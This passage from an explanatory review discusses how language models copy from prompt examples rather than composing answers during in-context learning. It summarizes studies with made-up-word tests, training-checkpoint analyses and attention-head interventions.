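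The same ambiguity arises when AI agents learn a computer task from a video. In *ICLWorld* (2026), weaker models succeeded 84.6% of the time in the exact situation they had watched but 46.2% of the time when the details changed, so much of their apparent learning was imitation. Frontier agents stayed above 85% in both conditions.

Mistakes can also reveal copying. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, count a wrong answer as a copying error if it is the answer to one of the examples. If a vowel-counting prompt pairs New York with 2 and Lyon with 1, then answering 1 or 2 for Florida is a copying error. On three simple word tasks, such as forming plurals, most of three small models' errors were copying errors. A wrong answer can match an example by chance, especially when the only plausible answers are a few small numbers, but this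 is much less likely with plurals. Switching off neurons that made copied answers more likely in vowel counting improved few-shot accuracy on a range of other tasks.

A prompt can also lower the score of the right answer in ways other than copying. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intrusion Pathway* that putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the output score of "Berlin". Some attention heads carried words from the irrelevant sentence forward. But in the heads most associated with the drop, support for "Berlin" fell mainly because they contributed less from the question itself. A good test of copying therefore needs a prompt in which copying leads to one particular wrong answer.

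### A test with made-up words

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built such a test. (They are a different group from the one that studied the ABA rule.) Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, shows three of the four possible combinations and asks for the fourth:

| Line in the prompt | What it shows |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | "small" adds -il |
| big trum = trum-or | "big" adds -or |
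| one fen = fen-um | "one" adds -um |
| many pab = pab-nak | "many" adds -nak |
| small one gib = gib-il-um | first combination |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | second combination |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | third combination |
| big many wug = | the question |

The correct answer under the definitions is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the endings of the closest example, "big one zud", will answer "wug-or-um". The actual prompts have two lines for each definition and combination, in random order. Every prompt uses new words and endings, so the model cannot have memorized the answer.

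Let $p_r$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct form and $p_c$ the probability that it gives to the copied one. The main measure is

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r}$$

If the copied form has a probability of 0.06 and the correct form 0.02, then $P(\text{copy})$ is 0.75. This measure ignores all other answers, so the researchers also recorded how often the correct form ranked first among the four possible combinations of endings (chance is 25%) and how often the model wrote the correct form without being given any options.

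Of the 17 models they tested, six had a $P(\text{copy})$ of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three fell in between. The table shows ten of the 17.

| Model | $P(\text{copy})$ | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.49 | 17% | 4% |
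| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.16 | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Size does not explain the split, since Pythia 12B prefers the copied form and Qwen3 1.7B, a seventh of its size, prefers the correct one. Within the Qwen and OLMo-2 families, though, size does seem to matter. The amount of training may explain part of the difference between families. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2 7B still preferred the copied form at 336 billion. But more training is not always enough, since OLMoE never came to prefer the correct form in 5 trillion tokens.

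A model can also have a high $P(\text{copy})$ without usually writing the copied form. Pythia 410M had the highest $P(\text{copy})$ of all the models but wrote the copied form on only 13% of prompts. More than half the time, it stopped after one ending. Pythia 12B wrote the copied form on 47% of prompts.

### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

To find out which tokens the models relied on, Yang and colleagues prevented the final position from attending to selected tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, the copied form was normally about eight times as probable as the correct one (geometric mean). When the final position could not attend to the ending of the closest example (-um in the prompt above), the correct form became about 13 times as probable as the copied one. In Qwen3 8B, blocking attention to the word "many" in the question made the copied form more probable.

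The Pythia models do use the question, however. When the researchers replaced the internal vector at the word "many" with the vector for "one", three Pythia models wrote the combination that "one" called for on 59% to 69% of prompts in which it had already appeared, and on at most 8% of prompts in which it had not. These models can apparently use the question to find a combination in the prompt but can rarely build a new one.

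The same measurements on saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B show how this ability developed:

| Event | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Answers usually begin with the right made-up word | 11 billion |
| First ending usually right when asked for alone | 76 billion |
| Half of the combinations shown in the prompt written correctly | 224 billion |
| Second ending usually right when asked for alone | 338 billion |
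| Requested word gains more influence than the closest ending | 336–630 billion |
| Missing form ranks first more than 25% of the time | 1.5 trillion |
| Missing form written freely on 15% of prompts | 3.6 trillion |

The model's output thus came to depend more on the question than on the example long before the model could answer reliably. The scoring may explain part of this delay, because influence can shift gradually, while accuracy improves only when the correct form outranks all three alternatives. At 630 billion tokens, the correct and copied forms were about equally probable, but the correct form still ranked first less than a quarter of the time, so one of the other two forms probably often ranked above both.

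The researchers also followed 16 other training series, and six ended above chance. Two of these, OLMo-3 7B and Comma, clearly followed the same order. OLMo-2 13B and SmolLM3 3B also switched before their accuracy rose, but the switch was less stable. Marin 8B had already passed both points by its first public checkpoint, and in an older OLMo model the balance kept fluctuating until after accuracy had passed chance. None of the ten series that ended below chance made a lasting switch. This suggests that control by the question is associated with success on the task, although four of the seven successful series come from the same developer.

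The order is less general than these results might suggest. A second version of the test replaced the words and endings with short codes. OLMo-2 7B rose above chance on this version after about 143 billion training tokens, a tenth of the tokens it needed with made-up words, and the switch in control came at about the same point. Pythia 2.8B even preferred the correct answer, with a $P(\text{copy})$ of 0.38, so whether a model prefers to copy can depend on the version of the test.

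### Suppressing copying and practising definitions

Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2 360M for about a billion tokens while penalizing ten copy-favouring heads for attending to the closest ending. The heads' attention to it fell from about a third to less than 1%, but the model still slightly favoured the copied form and never wrote the correct one, which suggests that copying was not the only obstacle.

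This shows that suppressing those heads does not create the missing ability, but doing so probably did not stop all copying. The closest ending still influenced the answer more than the requested word did, so the information must have reached the end of the prompt another way. Şahin and colleagues had the same difficulty when they penalized prefix-matching attention.

The researchers tested Pythia's induction heads by taking the 16 heads that scored highest on repeated random tokens and replacing their outputs at the answer position with outputs from other prompts. When Pythia 2.8B was given the correct beginning of the answer, this change raised how often it chose the right ending from 18% to 49%. But when it had to write the whole answer, its accuracy on the missing combination rose only from 5% to 11%, and its accuracy on combinations already in the prompt fell from 81% to 56%. The induction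 heads had been pushing the model towards the wrong ending, but also helping it write answers that it could copy.

Much better results came from training on documents that each defined a small set of endings and then contained questions about combinations of them, with answers. When such documents replaced 3% of the text in a billion tokens of further training, SmolLM2 1.7B wrote the missing form on 99% of test prompts, compared with 1% after further training on ordinary text. Real passages that only defined a term and later used it did not have this effect.

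In one variant of the training, tested on the 360-million-parameter model, every combination that a document asked for had already appeared in that document with another made-up word. The model could have answered by finding the same two attributes and copying their endings. This training still worked about as well as training on documents with a missing combination, so the model learned to combine definitions even from examples it could have solved by copying.

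Fine-tuning Pythia 1.4B on similar prompts suggests how this might happen. After 250 steps, the model still ranked the copied form above the correct one, and the closest ending had several times its original influence. By step 500, the correct form ranked first on half of the prompts, and later on 70% to 78%. Copying seems to have grown stronger just before the model learned to combine the endings. This is consistent with copying being a useful step, but it is a single run, and the order of events doesn't show causation. In two runs that trained directly on missing combinations, accuracy rose within the first 20 steps, at about the same time as control switched or slightly earlier, so the long delay in OLMo-2 7B is not inherent to the task.

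The skill also transferred little to tasks unlike those the models had practised. After similar training, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the missing form on at least 91% of prompts but did not improve overall on other tests of combining instructions. Two of them did worse on one such test. In a separate experiment, SmolLM2 1.7B practised exercises containing a definition of a label or rule, followed by a question about it. Its accuracy at classifying questions with made-up labels rose by 17.6 percentage points, but it did no better on the made-up words.

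### When copying comes before suppression

Copying can also make a model temporarily worse at a task during ordinary training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) gave Pythia checkpoints unfinished sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. One sentence begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but early in training the models preferred "John". Choosing between the two names, Pythia 160M was right only 32% of the time at step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens), although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Its accuracy later rose to nearly 100%. Nine other training runs of the same size also fell below chance.

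The dip reflects only which of the two names the model prefers. At the lowest point of the dip, Pythia 160M gave "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and it almost always ranked some other word first.

Dahiya and Blondin traced much of the wrong preference to a group of heads that copied the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the preference for "Mary" over "John" increased in all four models they tested. When they changed only the name that the heads read at the first mention of "John", the heads supported the new name instead. The heads probably did not copy by literal prefix matching, since the word after the earlier "to" was "the".

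The finished model has another head that lowers the score of the repeated name. At the low point, this head in Pythia 160M gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. Dahiya and Blondin put only the finished head's weights into the early model. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, this closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap to the finished model, and accuracy rose to between 69% and 89%. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left accuracy below chance, so training had changed what the head computed as well as how strongly it acted.

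Some attention heads perform copy suppression, meaning they make the model less likely to repeat a word from the prompt. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such head in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

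Copy suppression may also explain why some heads with high prefix-matching scores make the correct token less likely. McDougall and colleagues found that heads which made the right continuation of repeated random tokens less likely also tended to suppress copied names. Copy suppression can also cause ablation to understate a copying head's contribution, because a suppressing head may have less to suppress once the copying head is removed. In the naming task, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after three copying heads were removed.

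Why copying comes first is uncertain. In a toy task, the right answer was usually the last of three symbols, but it was the middle one if the first and last were the same. All ten small models trained on this mixture fell below chance on the rarer case at some point in training. A common copying rule with a rarer exception can therefore cause a dip in accuracy on the exception, and ordinary text may contain a similar mixture. A test of subject-verb agreement showed no comparable reversal, so the pattern is not universal.

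### Better copying and better learning

The two studies are strong evidence against the idea that models that copy better are also better in-context learners. On these tasks, models had to copy more selectively to improve. Pythia 12B completes random strings almost perfectly, yet it ranked the missing form first on only 7% of prompts, well below chance. It learned to copy such strings between training steps 512 and 1,000, but at step 2,000 it was right on only 42% of the naming prompts.

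Neither study shows that copying is unnecessary. Every part of "wug-or-nak" is in the prompt, and OLMo-2 7B could reproduce the made-up word and the separate endings long before it could combine them. The test distinguishes between copying a whole pattern from one place and assembling parts from several places, but assembling them may depend on copying each part. In the naming task, the right answer is also a word from the prompt. Neither task requires a model to retrieve an answer such as "Cairo" from its weights. The HAPAX models could do that about as well as an ordinary model, even though they copied poorly.

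A single artificial task also cannot establish that in-context learning in general develops in this order. Replacing made-up words with codes shifted one model's progress by more than a trillion training tokens. In a version based on Quechua nouns, most models that did well when each ending was a separate token did badly with standard spelling, so failure on this test may partly reflect trouble with word fragments. The test also reveals little about stronger models, since Qwen3 8B already ranks the correct form first every time. Comparing them would require a harder version, perhaps with more attributes or with several examples that suggest different wrong answers.
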